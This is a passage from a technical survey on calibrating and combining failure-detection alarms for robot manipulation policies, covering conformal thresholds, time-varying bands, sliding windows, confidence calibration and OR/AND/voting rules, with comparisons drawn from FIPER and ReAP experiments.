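Many papers skip the correction from N to N + 1 and take the plain quantile of the peaks. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), for example, uses the 0.9 quantile for every method and task. The difference shrinks as the calibration set grows. If a designer with 10 rollouts and a 10% target takes the ninth smallest peak as the threshold, the peak of a new successful rollout exceeds it with probability 2/11, or 18%. With 50 rollouts and the 45th smallest peak, the probability is 12%.

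Römer and colleagues averaged their results over ten targets from 1% to 10%, but had only ten calibration rollouts for each of their two real tasks. By the formula above, ten rollouts can support only the 10% target. They also found that no target was best, because a stricter one reduced both false alarms and detections, leaving accuracy largely unchanged. The choice of α therefore depends on whether false alarms or missed detections are worse.

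### Bands that follow the task

A constant threshold doesn't account for the phases of a task. Suppose a score in successful mug rollouts averages 0.5 while the gripper closes on the mug and 0.2 while the arm carries it. The threshold has to be above 0.5 to avoid frequent false alarms during the grasp, so a score of 0.5 during the carry raises no alarm, although it is far above normal for that phase.

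A functional band is a threshold that varies over the rollout. The designer splits the successful rollouts into groups A and B. Group A provides the mean score μ(t) at each time t and a typical spread m(t). For each rollout i in group B, the designer computes its largest deviation, measured in units of that spread:

Rᵢ = the highest value over t of (sᵢ(t) − μ(t)) / m(t)

If q is the (1 − α) quantile of these deviations, the threshold is

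δ(t) = μ(t) + q · m(t)

If the spread is 0.1 during the grasp and 0.05 during the carry, and q is 2.5, the threshold is 0.75 during the grasp and 0.325 during the carry. A score of 0.5 therefore raises an alarm only during the carry. Each rollout contributes one number, its largest deviation, so the argument about ranks still holds, provided that q includes the N + 1 correction.

Splitting the rollouts leaves less data for each group. Liu and colleagues put about 30% of their successful rollouts in group A and 70% in group B. With 50 rollouts, that leaves 35 for q, so the strictest target the band can guarantee is 1/36, or 2.8%. With 10 rollouts, it is 12.5%. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) also uses two groups, but *Foresight* (2026) computes the mean, the spread and q from the same rollouts. Rollouts used to set the mean tend to lie closer to it than new ones do, so q is likely to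 be slightly too small. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses an uncorrected quantile for its band, so it treats the stated error level as approximate. Liu and colleagues do the same and claim no guarantee for a finite number of rollouts.

Bands also assume that successful rollouts follow a similar schedule, because they compare the score at time t with scores from successful rollouts at the same time. If the robot needs a second attempt to grasp the mug, the rest of the rollout runs late, and the grasp's scores are compared with the low threshold meant for the carry. Römer and colleagues recommend a constant threshold when successful rollouts differ in their timing. They add that a band needs enough calibration rollouts at every time step, which is a problem near the end because most successful rollouts have already finished.

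One remedy is to measure time as a fraction of the task. During calibration, Liu and colleagues rescale each successful rollout to 100 positions. The length of the current rollout is unknown at runtime, so the monitor uses the average length of the successful calibration rollouts. If that average is 20 seconds, the monitor applies the middle threshold after 10 seconds and keeps using the final threshold if the rollout runs past 20 seconds.

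### Pointwise thresholds

A pointwise threshold also varies over time, but the designer sets it separately at each step, to the (1 − α) quantile of that step's scores from successful runs. It therefore fits the scores more closely than a band does, so it is lower and raises alarms earlier.

α sets the false alarm rate at each step, not over a whole rollout. With α = 5%, about one successful rollout in twenty crosses the threshold at any given step, but different rollouts can cross at different steps, so more than 5% may raise a false alarm overall. If the scores at fifty steps were independent, only 0.95⁵⁰, or 8%, of successful rollouts would stay below the threshold throughout, and the other 92% would raise a false alarm. Real scores change gradually, so the actual rate is lower, but it can't be calculated from α alone.

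*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) shows the effect of counting steps instead of rollouts. Mahato and Ren trained a linear classifier on OpenVLA's activations to recognise the steps just before a failure. With a black rectangle covering part of the image, the classifier separated these steps from earlier ones in failed rollouts with an AUROC of 0.972. They set a constant threshold at the 95th percentile of individual scores from an undisturbed run. On that same run, the monitor started an average of 3.32 separate warnings per rollout. Some of these may have been justified, since the undisturbed policy failed in 43 of 100 rollouts in the main test. Mahato and Ren call the percentile a calibration rule, not a safety guarantee.

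Römer and colleagues compared three types of threshold in FIPER, which raises an alarm when both its novelty and entropy signals have crossed their thresholds. Pointwise thresholds detected 91% of failures but raised false alarms in 35% of successful rollouts. Bands detected 72% of failures with 16% false alarms, and constant conformal thresholds detected 59% with 13% false alarms. Alarms came 30% of the way into the rollout with pointwise thresholds, and 45% to 47% of the way with the others. Time-weighted accuracy was slightly higher with pointwise thresholds, at 0.65 compared with 0.62 and 0.61 for the others. Römer and colleagues conclude that conformal thresholds are better suited to detecting failures than to predicting them.

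### Six ways to calibrate the same score

Liu and colleagues ran the most direct comparison. They kept the scores of ReAP's image detector fixed and changed the thresholds, combining bands and pointwise quantiles with three ways of measuring time. Absolute time counts steps from the start, normalised time uses the fraction of the task as described above, and staged time divides the task into ten stages with one threshold each. The false-alarm rates in the table were calculated from the other two columns using the formula for time-weighted accuracy, and are not published figures. All values are averages over five targets from 5% to 25%, so the average target is 15%.

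| Threshold | OpenVLA: time-weighted accuracy | Detection time | False alarms | π₀: time-weighted accuracy | Detection time | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised time, band | 0.67 | 0.45 | 21% | 0.75 | 0.47 | 3% |
| Normalised time, pointwise | 0.57 | 0.15 | 70% | 0.70 | 0.32 | 28% |
| Absolute time, band | 0.54 | 0.69 | 24% | 0.69 | 0.53 | 9% |
| Absolute time, pointwise | 0.49 | 0.20 | 82% | 0.71 | 0.30 | 28% |
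| Staged time, band | 0.50 | 0.98 | 3% | 0.63 | 0.70 | 3% |
| Staged time, pointwise | 0.52 | 0.78 | 17% | 0.66 | 0.49 | 20% |

The band in normalised time worked best for both policies. On OpenVLA, changing only the thresholds lowered the detector's score from 0.67 to 0.49, slightly worse than never raising an alarm. That drop is larger than the gap between ReAP's detector and the best competing method in the same benchmark, which scored 0.62. Reviewers comparing two signals should therefore first check whether their thresholds were equally good.

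Pointwise thresholds in normalised or absolute time gave the earliest alarms and by far the most false ones, as expected from the calculation with fifty steps. Staged bands detected almost nothing on OpenVLA before the end, probably because Liu and colleagues built them from the highest score in each stage, which raises the threshold for the whole stage.

The ranking may not hold for other signals, whose scores rise and fall at different moments. Liu and colleagues therefore chose the calibration variant for most methods, including their own, on a separate validation set. They then fitted the thresholds on the successful calibration rollouts and measured performance on a third set.

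### Single steps, sliding windows and running totals

Before setting a threshold, the designer has to decide how many queries the score should cover. A single-step score uses only the latest query, a sliding window adds up the scores from the last w queries, and a running total adds up all scores since the start.

Suppose a score is normally 1 per query. In one rollout it jumps to 5 for a single query because a shadow passes over the counter. In another it rises to 3 and stays there because the gripper is losing the mug. Judged by single-query scores, the shadow looks more dangerous. But when the scores are summed over a window of five queries, the shadow's sum peaks at 9, while the slipping mug's eventually reaches 15. A threshold of 10 then raises an alarm only for the mug, at the third elevated query, which is 0.8 seconds after the first if the policy runs every 400 milliseconds.

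The results of Römer and colleagues follow this pattern. Single-step scores flagged most successful rollouts, and a sliding window removed many of these false alarms while delaying detection only slightly. Running totals mostly respond to the greater length of failed rollouts, so their alarms come late, as already described for STAC. However, a running total never falls, so its final value is also its peak. Agia uses this property to calibrate STAC with only one number from the end of each rollout.

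Two details weaken the case for sliding windows a little. First, the single-step comparison used only pointwise thresholds, with which any isolated spike can trigger an alarm. With a constant threshold, random network distillation on its own worked best with a window of one query. Second, the best window for entropy on its own was 45 queries, but the longest rollouts had only 38 queries in the task with the T-shaped object and 22 in a task where a robot pushes a chair, so in those tasks the window never drops an old score and is the same as a running total.

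A longer window generally improves accuracy but delays alarms, so its length should depend on the application. Römer and colleagues suggest that early warnings may be worth extra false alarms for a surgical assistant. A longer window may suit a warehouse better, because a misplaced object there is often not dangerous and a person has to check every false alarm.

The designer has to apply the chosen window to the calibration rollouts before taking their peaks. The monitor in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) does this with a weighted average over 50 samples that gives recent samples the most weight.

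### What the guarantee covers

For a single signal, exact conformal calibration limits the probability that the monitor raises a false alarm at any point during a new successful rollout from the same distribution as the calibration rollouts. This limit changes when the monitor combines alarms from several signals.

The guarantee limits false alarms but does not ensure that the monitor detects failures. If the score were a random number unrelated to the robot, the procedure would still produce a threshold with at most 10% false alarms. The monitor would then detect only about 10% of failures, or slightly more if failed rollouts last longer than successful ones.

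The false-alarm guarantee also fails to hold when conditions change. FIPER's conformal thresholds were set to raise false alarms in 5.5% of successful rollouts on average, but they did so in 13% to 16%. Römer and colleagues attribute this to test rollouts with altered objects and positions, which the calibration set did not contain. Recalibrating with successful rollouts from the changed scene is a partial remedy. When Xu and colleagues did this on their real robot, most methods became more accurate than with the original thresholds. However, each new environment requires a new set of successful rollouts, which are hard to collect where the policy rarely succeeds.

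Conditions can also change without anyone altering the scene. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* lists hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in operator behaviour. It also notes that consecutive measurements are correlated and therefore not exchangeable. Taking one peak per rollout deals with correlation within rollouts but not between them. Fifty rollouts from a single morning share the same light and camera position, and may be a poor guide to conditions the following month.

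Evidence is mixed on whether thresholds transfer to new tasks. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* reports that its scores in successful rollouts were similar on familiar and unfamiliar tasks, which suggests that its thresholds would transfer. Thresholds on novelty scores are less likely to, because the scores themselves transfer poorly. Even on familiar tasks, the false-alarm guarantee applies to the mixture of tasks as a whole, not to each task. If a robot performs ten tasks equally often, a 10% false-alarm rate could mean a false alarm in every successful rollout of one task and none in the others. Separate thresholds for each task avoid this, but each needs its own calibration rollouts.

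The calibration rollouts must also be kept out of the monitor's training data. Römer and colleagues trained their novelty detector on the same successful rollouts they used for calibration. They report that this worked well in practice, but acknowledge that the proof requires separate sets. A network tends to give lower novelty scores to rollouts it was trained on, so a threshold set on those rollouts may be too low for new ones.

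Tuning on test data also makes the reported numbers less reliable. Römer and colleagues chose each method's window length and threshold type by its time-weighted accuracy on the same tasks they report results for. They did this for every method, so the comparison between methods is reasonably fair, but the scores are probably somewhat better than a designer would get on new data.

### Confidence calibration is something else

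"Calibration" can refer to thresholds or to confidence. A conformal threshold of 0.8 means that few successful rollouts score above 0.8, not that a rollout with that score has an 80% chance of failing. A model's confidence is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occur, so about 80% of the rollouts it gives an 80% chance of success should succeed. Confidence calibration matters when a monitor acts on the probability itself, for example by asking for help when confidence in a predicted intent falls below 80%.

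The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, define it by sorting predictions into K groups with similar confidence. If group k contains n_k of the N predictions, with an average confidence f_k and an actual success rate y_k, then

expected calibration error = Σ (n_k / N) · |f_k − y_k|

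Here is an invented example with 100 rollouts. The last column applies a correction called temperature scaling.

| Stated confidence | Rollouts | Actual success rate | Gap | Confidence after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 50 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 0.60 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| 0.30 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The expected calibration error is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.12. The model overestimates the chance of success for its best rollouts and underestimates it for its worst.

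Temperature scaling pulls such extreme values toward 50%. It converts a confidence p to its logit, log(p / (1 − p)), divides the logit by a constant T called the temperature, and converts the result back to a confidence. With T = 2, a confidence of 0.90 has a logit of 2.20, which is halved to 1.10 and converts back to 0.75. The error in the example drops from 0.12 to 0.04. The designer chooses the T that makes the observed outcomes most likely. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues use a slightly more general version that multiplies the logit by one constant and adds another.

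Temperature scaling needs both failed and successful rollouts, whereas conformal thresholds need only successful ones. Temperature scaling also leaves the order of the confidences unchanged, so it does not make a signal better at separating failures from successes. If a designer uses the single-step risk 1 − p as the score and recalculates a constant conformal threshold after scaling, the monitor raises the same alarms as before.

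A low calibration error does not by itself make a model useful. If a policy succeeds in 80% of rollouts, a model that always outputs 80% is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which rollouts will fail. The Brier score penalises this lack of discrimination. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), and it equals the sum of a calibration term and a term for the uncertainty that the predictions leave unresolved. For the constant prediction, the calibration term is zero and the other term is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

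The monitor needs to estimate the chance of success at every step of a rollout, but the outcome is known only at the end. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues show that the probabilities a policy assigns to its individual actions are not enough for this estimate. For example, the gripper's state doesn't matter while an arm moves without holding anything. If the demonstrators opened and closed it at random during such movements, the policy will give both actions similar probabilities, even in a rollout that is certain to succeed. Their method trains each step's prediction to match the next step's, and only the last prediction to match the outcome. On unseen tasks in simulation and on a real arm, it gave lower Brier scores than standard classifiers trained directly on the final outcome. It worked even when its only input was the action probabilities, because it had learned from the outcomes how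 those probabilities relate to success.

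## Combining alarms with OR, AND and voting rules

Setting a threshold on each signal gives a monitor several yes-or-no alarms, which a rule then combines into one decision. An OR rule raises the alarm when any signal crosses its threshold, and an AND rule only when all of them do. A voting rule requires alarms from at least k of the n signals, so OR and AND are the cases k = 1 and k = n.

Suppose we monitor the ten mug rollouts with three signals. Image novelty, with its threshold of 0.45, raises alarms in rollouts 3, 7, 8 and 9. Action-chunk entropy raises alarms in rollouts 7 and 8, and in rollout 5, where the arm hesitated before succeeding. A wrong-goal signal, which compares the predicted release point with the coaster the user wants, raises an alarm only in rollout 10.

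| Rule | Failures detected (of 7, 8, 9, 10) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Any signal (OR) | 7, 8, 9, 10 | 3, 5 |
| At least two of the three | 7, 8 | none |
| All three (AND) | none | none |
| Wrong goal, or novelty and entropy together | 7, 8, 10 | none |

The AND rule detects nothing because no rollout is both a fumble and a confident error. Voting has a milder version of the same problem. It requires alarms from any two signals, so it misses rollout 10, which only the wrong-goal signal can detect. The nested rule in the last row requires agreement only between the two signals that raise false alarms.

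### Limits on false alarms

Suppose each of three signals raises a false alarm in at most 10% of successful rollouts. Over 1,000 successful rollouts they produce at most 300 alarms between them, counting each signal at most once per rollout. Under OR, every flagged rollout uses up at least one of these alarms, so the monitor flags at most 300. Under two-of-three voting, each flagged rollout uses up at least two, so the limit is 150. Under AND it is 100. In general, if each of n signals has a false-alarm rate of at most a, then

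false-alarm rate of a k-of-n rule ≤ n·a / k

For two signals, this gives at most a under AND and at most 2a under OR. The count does not require the alarms to be independent, so these limits hold whether or not the alarms tend to coincide.

*Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote* (Gasparin and Ramdas, 2024) proves the same limit for a different problem, combining several ranges that are each meant to contain an unknown value. A range that misses the value corresponds to a false alarm. The limit for two-of-three voting is 1.5a, and the paper shows that it can be reached. With a = 10%, this happens when each of the three pairs of signals raises false alarms together in a separate 5% of successful rollouts. Each signal belongs to two pairs, so its false-alarm rate is 10%, but the vote flags 15% of successful rollouts. If the three signals always raised alarms together, the vote would flag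 10%.

AND and OR also respond differently when one signal's threshold stops working. AND flags a successful rollout only if every signal flags it, so its false-alarm rate is no higher than the lowest rate among the signals. OR flags the rollout if any signal does, so its rate is at least as high as the highest. If a new tablecloth raises the false-alarm rate of image novelty to 80% while that of entropy stays at 10%, AND's rate is at most 10% and OR's is at least 80%.

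A designer can keep the false alarm rate of an OR of two signals at or below a by setting each signal's target to a/2. The lower targets reduce sensitivity. In the mug task, halving the novelty signal's target from 30% to 15% reduced the number of failures it detected from three to one. Lower targets also require more calibration data. A single signal with a 10% target needs at least 9 successful rollouts, while two signals at 5% need 19 and three signals at 3.3% need 29.

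Halving is wasteful when the signals raise false alarms in the same rollouts, because the combined rate is then well below the sum. The designer can avoid this by calibrating the OR rule as a whole:

1. Set a provisional threshold for each signal on one group of successful rollouts, and divide each score by it.
2. At every step of a second group of rollouts, keep only the largest of the scaled scores.
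3. Record the peak of this combined score in each of those rollouts, and apply the conformal procedure to the peaks.

The resulting limit applies directly to the combined monitor. For an AND rule that requires simultaneous alarms, the designer keeps the smallest scaled score instead. For a k-of-n vote, the designer keeps the k-th largest.

### Three independent signals

If the signals' errors are independent, the designer can calculate the exact rates. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) gives the standard formulas for sensors that each send one bit to a central decision-maker. When all n signals have detection rate d, the combined detection rate is

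- OR: 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ
- AND: dⁿ
- k of n: the sum, over j from k to n, of C(n, j) · dʲ · (1 − d)ⁿ⁻ʲ

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j signals out of n. The same formulas with the false-alarm rate f in place of d give the combined false-alarm rate. The table uses three signals with d = 60% and f = 10%. Its last column applies Bayes' rule to a policy that fails in 5% of rollouts.

| Rule | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Limit without independence | Balanced accuracy | Share of alarms that are genuine |
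|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One signal alone | 60% | 10% | 10% | 0.75 | 24% |
| OR | 93.6% | 27.1% | 30% | 0.83 | 15% |
| Two of three | 64.8% | 2.8% | 15% | 0.81 | 55% |
| AND | 21.6% | 0.1% | 10% | 0.61 | 92% |

Two-of-three voting lowers both error rates compared with a single signal. OR has the highest balanced accuracy, but 85% of its alarms would interrupt a robot that was doing fine.

For identical, independent sensors, *Theoretical Bounds in Minimax Decentralized Hypothesis Testing* (2013) notes that the number of alarms contains all the useful information, so the best rule is always to raise an alarm when at least k of the n sensors do. The right k depends on how often the robot fails and what each error costs. Suppose each of three independent signals alarms in 60% of failed rollouts and 10% of successful ones. Exactly one alarm is then (0.6 × 0.4²) / (0.1 × 0.9²) = 1.19 times as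 likely in a failed rollout as in a successful one, while two alarms are 16 times as likely and three are 216 times as likely. If 5% of rollouts fail, the probability of failure is 5.9% after one alarm, 46% after two and 92% after three. A single alarm changes the probability little because the other two signals' silence is evidence against failure.

Acting on a lone alarm is therefore worthwhile only if a missed failure is more than about 16 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is between 1.2 and 16 times as bad, two-of-three voting is better. With a policy that fails in 40% of rollouts, a lone alarm is worth acting on once a miss is 1.3 times as bad as a false alarm. OR thus suits unreliable policies and serious failures, and a designer who improves the policy may need to change the rule. When the signals differ in quality, a plain count of alarms is no longer the best way to combine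 them, which is one reason to consider weighted sums.

### Signals that overlap

*Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* explains that the literature on medical tests often assumes the tests are independent, because this simplifies the mathematics and because manufacturers typically do not report how their tests depend on one another. Papers on robot monitors also rarely report how their alarms depend on one another.

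For two signals, the correction is a single covariance term, as in the formulas that *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs* applies to tests for a disease of sheep. If c is the covariance between the two alarms across failed rollouts, then

- AND detects d₁d₂ + c
- OR detects d₁ + d₂ − d₁d₂ − c

The false-alarm rates follow the same pattern, with the covariance taken across successful rollouts. For two signals that each have a 60% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, the results are:

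| Correlation between the alarms | OR: detection | OR: false alarms | AND: detection | AND: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 19% | 36% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 14.5% | 48% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 60% | 10% | 60% | 10% |

As the correlation rises, the performance of both rules approaches that of a single signal. But the correlation can differ between failures and successes, which affects the choice of rule. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) concludes that OR benefits from tests that are negatively correlated among the ill and positively correlated among the healthy, and that the opposite holds for AND. In a monitor, OR therefore suits signals that catch different failures but share their false alarms, while AND suits signals that catch the same failures but raise different false alarms. If the two signals in the table had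 a correlation of 0.5 in failures and 0 in successes, AND would detect 48% of failures with 1% false alarms. With the correlations swapped, it would detect 36% with 5.5% false alarms.

Fanshawe and colleagues also show how misleading the independence assumption can be. In their data, 1,309 patients had the same stool test for bowel cancer twice, and ten of them had cancer. The first test detected nine of the ten and gave false positives in 9.9% of the patients without cancer. If the two tests' errors were independent, combining them with OR should detect 99% of cancers. But the repeat test found no additional cancer, and the combined false-positive rate rose to 13.6%. Ten cancers are too few for a precise estimate, but a designer who joins two similar novelty scores with OR should likewise expect more false alarms and few new detections.

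### When two alarms count as agreeing

Signals can cross their thresholds at different times in a rollout, so an AND rule must define when signals agree. A simultaneous AND requires all signals to be above their thresholds at the same query. A latched AND stores each alarm and triggers once every signal has raised one.

Suppose that in a successful rollout, the cereal box comes into view at 5 seconds and the arm hesitates briefly at 12 seconds. Novelty crosses its threshold only at 5 seconds, and entropy only at 12. The latched rule raises a false alarm at 12 seconds, and the simultaneous rule raises none. But the simultaneous rule can miss a failure if entropy peaks while the gripper fumbles and is back below its threshold by the time the fallen mug makes the image unfamiliar.

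The latched rule flags every rollout that the simultaneous rule flags, either at the same time or earlier. Both rules obey the limit of a, because they require every signal to have crossed its threshold at some point. A compromise is to keep each alarm active for a fixed time, such as two seconds. Sliding windows have a similar effect. For example, FIPER uses a simultaneous AND, but its scores are sums over the last 25 and 50 queries, so a short peak in one signal can still count when the other rises later.

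A simultaneous AND is impractical when signals update at different rates. A vision-language model that answers every 14 seconds will rarely raise an alarm at the same query as an entropy score. OR doesn't require alarms to coincide, and Agia's combined monitor, Sentinel, uses it to let each detector raise alarms at its own rate.

### FIPER: AND works better

Römer and colleagues compared AND with OR for combining FIPER's two signals, random network distillation and action-chunk entropy. Their figures are averages over five tasks and ten calibration targets. Detection times are averages over detected failures.

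| Rule | Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Detection time | Time-weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Pointwise | 91% | 35% | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| AND | Band | 72% | 16% | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| AND | Constant conformal | 59% | 13% | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| OR | Pointwise | 100% | 95% | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| OR | Band | 98% | 82% | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| OR | Constant conformal | 93% | 57% | 0.20 | 0.59 |

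With pointwise thresholds, the OR rule detects every failure but also raises false alarms in 95% of successful rollouts. Its time-weighted accuracy is 0.51, barely better than that of a monitor that always raises an alarm at the start.

OR needs stricter thresholds, so comparing the rules with the same thresholds slightly disadvantages it. It is better to compare settings with similar detection rates. OR with constant thresholds detects 93% of failures and AND with pointwise thresholds detects 91%, but OR has 57% false alarms and AND has 35%. OR does raise alarms earlier, 20% of the way into the rollout instead of 30%.

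Römer and colleagues prove that combining signals with AND keeps the false-alarm limit of the individual signals. The proof covers bands and constant conformal thresholds but not the pointwise thresholds behind FIPER's best result, so that result has no such guarantee. The tuning on test tasks described earlier probably inflates it too.

The altered test scenes that raised AND's false-alarm rate above its 5.5% target raised OR's far more, because OR includes the false alarms from every signal with an unreliable threshold. If two signals each met the 5.5% target, OR's rate would be at most 11%, but its actual rates with conformal thresholds were 57% and 82%.

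The experiment is weaker evidence for combining the two signals than it first appears. With pointwise thresholds, false-alarm rates of 35% under AND and 95% under OR require the two signals' separate rates to add up to at least 130%. Entropy alone had a rate of about 44% in the main comparison, so novelty must have flagged roughly 86% of successful rollouts or more. When one signal is nearly always on, an AND rule behaves much like the other signal alone. In the three simulated tasks, adding novelty to entropy reduced false alarms by only one to three percentage points. The largest improvement was in the chair-pushing task, where false alarms fell from 40% to 7%, but that task had only 20 test rollouts. With that task excluded, entropy alone had a slightly higher average time-weighted accuracy than the combination.

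Römer and colleagues suggest using OR instead of AND where early and complete detection matters most, for example where a failure could directly endanger people or damage expensive objects. They advise pairing OR with constant conformal thresholds. A designer who follows this advice should expect many interruptions, so the robot has to be able to respond to alarms often and still do its task.

### ReAP: OR works better

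Liu and colleagues found the opposite in October 2026. They compared OR with a latched AND for ReAP's two branches, the image detector and the predictor, on four combinations of policy and simulated benchmark. The detection and false-alarm rates below are calculated from the published averages, using the formulas for balanced and time-weighted accuracy. A miss counts as a detection time of 1.

| Policy | Rule | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Detection time | Balanced accuracy | Time-weighted accuracy |
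|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | OR | 81% | 27% | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| OpenVLA | AND | 64% | 16% | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| π₀ | OR | 78% | 5% | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| π₀ | AND | 62% | 2% | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| π₀.₅ | OR | 86% | 29% | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| π₀.₅ | AND | 85% | 24% | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Fast-WAM | OR | 66% | 11% | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Fast-WAM | AND | 52% | 5% | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.61 |

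OR has the higher time-weighted accuracy in all four settings and the higher balanced accuracy in three. The exception is π₀.₅, where AND detects almost as many failures with fewer false alarms. AND's alarms come later in every setting because the monitor has to wait for the slower branch.

Combining the two branches with OR raises time-weighted accuracy by only 0.006 to 0.025 over the better branch, and the smallest gain is well within the variation between training runs. On π₀.₅, OR's balanced accuracy is slightly lower than that of either branch alone. AND has lower time-weighted accuracy than the better branch in every setting, so by this measure it would be better to use that branch alone than to combine the two with AND.

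Each branch had an average false-alarm target of 15%, which, if met, would limit OR to 30% and AND to 15%. OR stayed within its limit, but AND reached 24% on π₀.₅. A latched AND flags a rollout only after both branches have raised alarms, so each branch must have had a false-alarm rate of at least 24% there. The two branches probably raised false alarms on many of the same rollouts, which would explain why requiring agreement removed so few of them.

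### Why the results differ

The main reason is probably that the two methods combine different kinds of signals. FIPER's novelty score responds to any change in the scene, harmless or not, and the entropy score can reject many of these false alarms. ReAP's branches, which were trained on failed as well as successful rollouts, raise fewer false alarms for a second signal to remove. Each branch also detects failures that the other misses, and AND discards those detections.

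The test conditions also contribute to the difference. FIPER's altered test scenes led to more false alarms, which favours AND, whereas Liu and colleagues calibrated and tested on separate rollouts of the same tasks.

AND's advantage over OR also depends on how the thresholds are set. In FIPER, AND's time-weighted accuracy is 0.14 higher than OR's with pointwise thresholds, 0.08 higher with bands and only 0.02 higher with constant thresholds, which is less than the variation between runs. The clear preference for AND therefore depends partly on thresholds that were too low for OR. The normalised-time bands that worked best for ReAP's image detector suit OR better than pointwise thresholds because they raise far fewer false alarms.

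ReAP's latched definition of AND explains at most part of OR's advantage on π₀ and Fast-WAM. Changing to a simultaneous definition could remove false alarms, but it could not detect more failures or detect them earlier. Even if it removed every false alarm and lost no detections, AND's time-weighted accuracy would rise to only 0.73 on π₀ and 0.64 on Fast-WAM, below OR's 0.78 and 0.65. On OpenVLA and π₀.₅, which have more false alarms to remove, a simultaneous AND could in principle outperform OR.

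Neither experiment tests a monitor on a robot that smoothly moves a mug to the wrong coaster, but *CheckVLA* (2026) shows why AND is risky for such failures. It divides robot executions by two scores with separate thresholds, the policy's uncertainty and the risk predicted by a world model, which forecasts the results of actions. It labels executions with low uncertainty and high predicted risk as confidently wrong. An AND of these two scores would miss all of them because it raises an alarm only when both scores are high.

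### Using a cheap signal to trigger a costly one

A monitor can save computation by running a fast signal continuously and computing a slow one only after the fast one raises an alarm. If it intervenes only when both raise an alarm, this is an AND rule. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* describes the equivalent practice in medicine, where a sensitive test comes first and a more specific, often more expensive one confirms the positives. If the errors are independent, the detection rates multiply, and so do the false-alarm rates.

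Suppose an image detector with a low threshold flags 95% of failures and 40% of successes. A vision-language model then confirms 80% of the flagged failures and 10% of the flagged successes. The sequence detects 76% of failures and raises false alarms on 4% of successes. If the robot fails in 5% of rollouts, the slow vision-language model runs in 43% of them. A stricter first threshold that flags 60% of failures and 5% of successes would cut this to 8% of rollouts, but the sequence would detect only 48% of failures. Fanshawe and colleagues note more generally that a weak first test limits the whole sequence, however good the next one is. The faster signal should therefore have a low threshold, and the slower one should remove the false alarms.

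Refreshing the policy's own scores less often can save a lot of computation. In *CheckVLA*, refreshing them at every new observation would add about 382 policy evaluations per episode, or around 26 seconds of computation if each took the 67 ms that Liu and colleagues measured for π₀.₅.

The difficulty is what the robot does while it waits. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, address this with a system called AESOP, which they tested on quadrotors and simulated self-driving cars:

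1. A small language model turns a description of the current scene into an embedding, and the detector compares it with embeddings from earlier normal operation. This runs 20 times per second on an onboard computer, 357 times as fast as querying GPT-4 over the network.
2. If nothing similar is in the stored experience, the system queries a large language model. The model decides whether the anomaly is harmless or requires one of several prepared interventions, such as landing somewhere else.
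3. Until the answer arrives, the motion planner allows only movements that leave both the original task and all the recovery plans possible. It does this for a fixed number of steps, chosen to cover the longest expected response time.

The third step makes the delay tolerable, but it requires a state in which waiting is safe. A quadrotor may have room to keep several landing sites within reach, and an arm holding a mug upright can often pause. The arm cannot safely pause once the mug is slipping, so the response to a slip should not depend on the slow check.

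One solution is to set two thresholds on the signal that takes less compute. The robot responds immediately if the score is above the upper threshold, continues if it is below the lower one, and runs the more compute-intensive check only if it is in between. Fanshawe and colleagues describe the same scheme for medical tests under the name "believe the extreme". The immediate responses add false alarms, so the upper threshold needs to be set for a low false-alarm rate.

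### Choosing a rule

The choice depends mainly on what each signal can detect and where its false alarms come from:

1. **Set the overall target.** Decide what false-alarm rate the operation can tolerate and roughly how much worse a missed failure is than a false alarm. With similar signals, the calculation for three independent signals gives a first idea of how many alarms should be necessary.
2. **Protect the specialists.** If only one signal can detect a dangerous failure, join it to the rest with OR. This applies to limits on force, speed and distance from people, and usually to a wrong-goal signal.
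3. **Look for false alarms that another signal can reject.** Run all signals on successful rollouts, including rollouts with harmless changes to the scene, and record which ones each signal flags. A signal that reacts to every new object is a candidate for AND, provided that its partner stays quiet in those rollouts.
4. **Check what AND would lose.** Successful rollouts show the cost of OR, which is extra false alarms, but not the cost of AND, which is missed failures. Without failed rollouts, a designer has no way to measure that cost. OR with stricter thresholds is then the safer default if false alarms are tolerable. If they are not, it is worth collecting some failures in simulation before relying on AND.
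5. **Use voting only for similar signals.** Two-of-three voting works well for several detectors that can all recognise the same failures and make different mistakes. It works badly when each detector covers a different failure.
6. **Calibrate the whole rule.** Recalculate the thresholds for each candidate rule so that all of them meet the same overall target, and compare their detection rates and detection times at that target. For a nested rule such as "novelty and entropy, or wrong goal", a limit of a on each signal gives an overall limit of 2a, since the AND part counts only once.
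7. **Put slow signals second.** If a signal is too slow or expensive to run continuously, let a cheap signal with a low threshold trigger it. Keep an immediate response for failures that develop faster than the slow signal can answer.

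## Adding scores into one risk score

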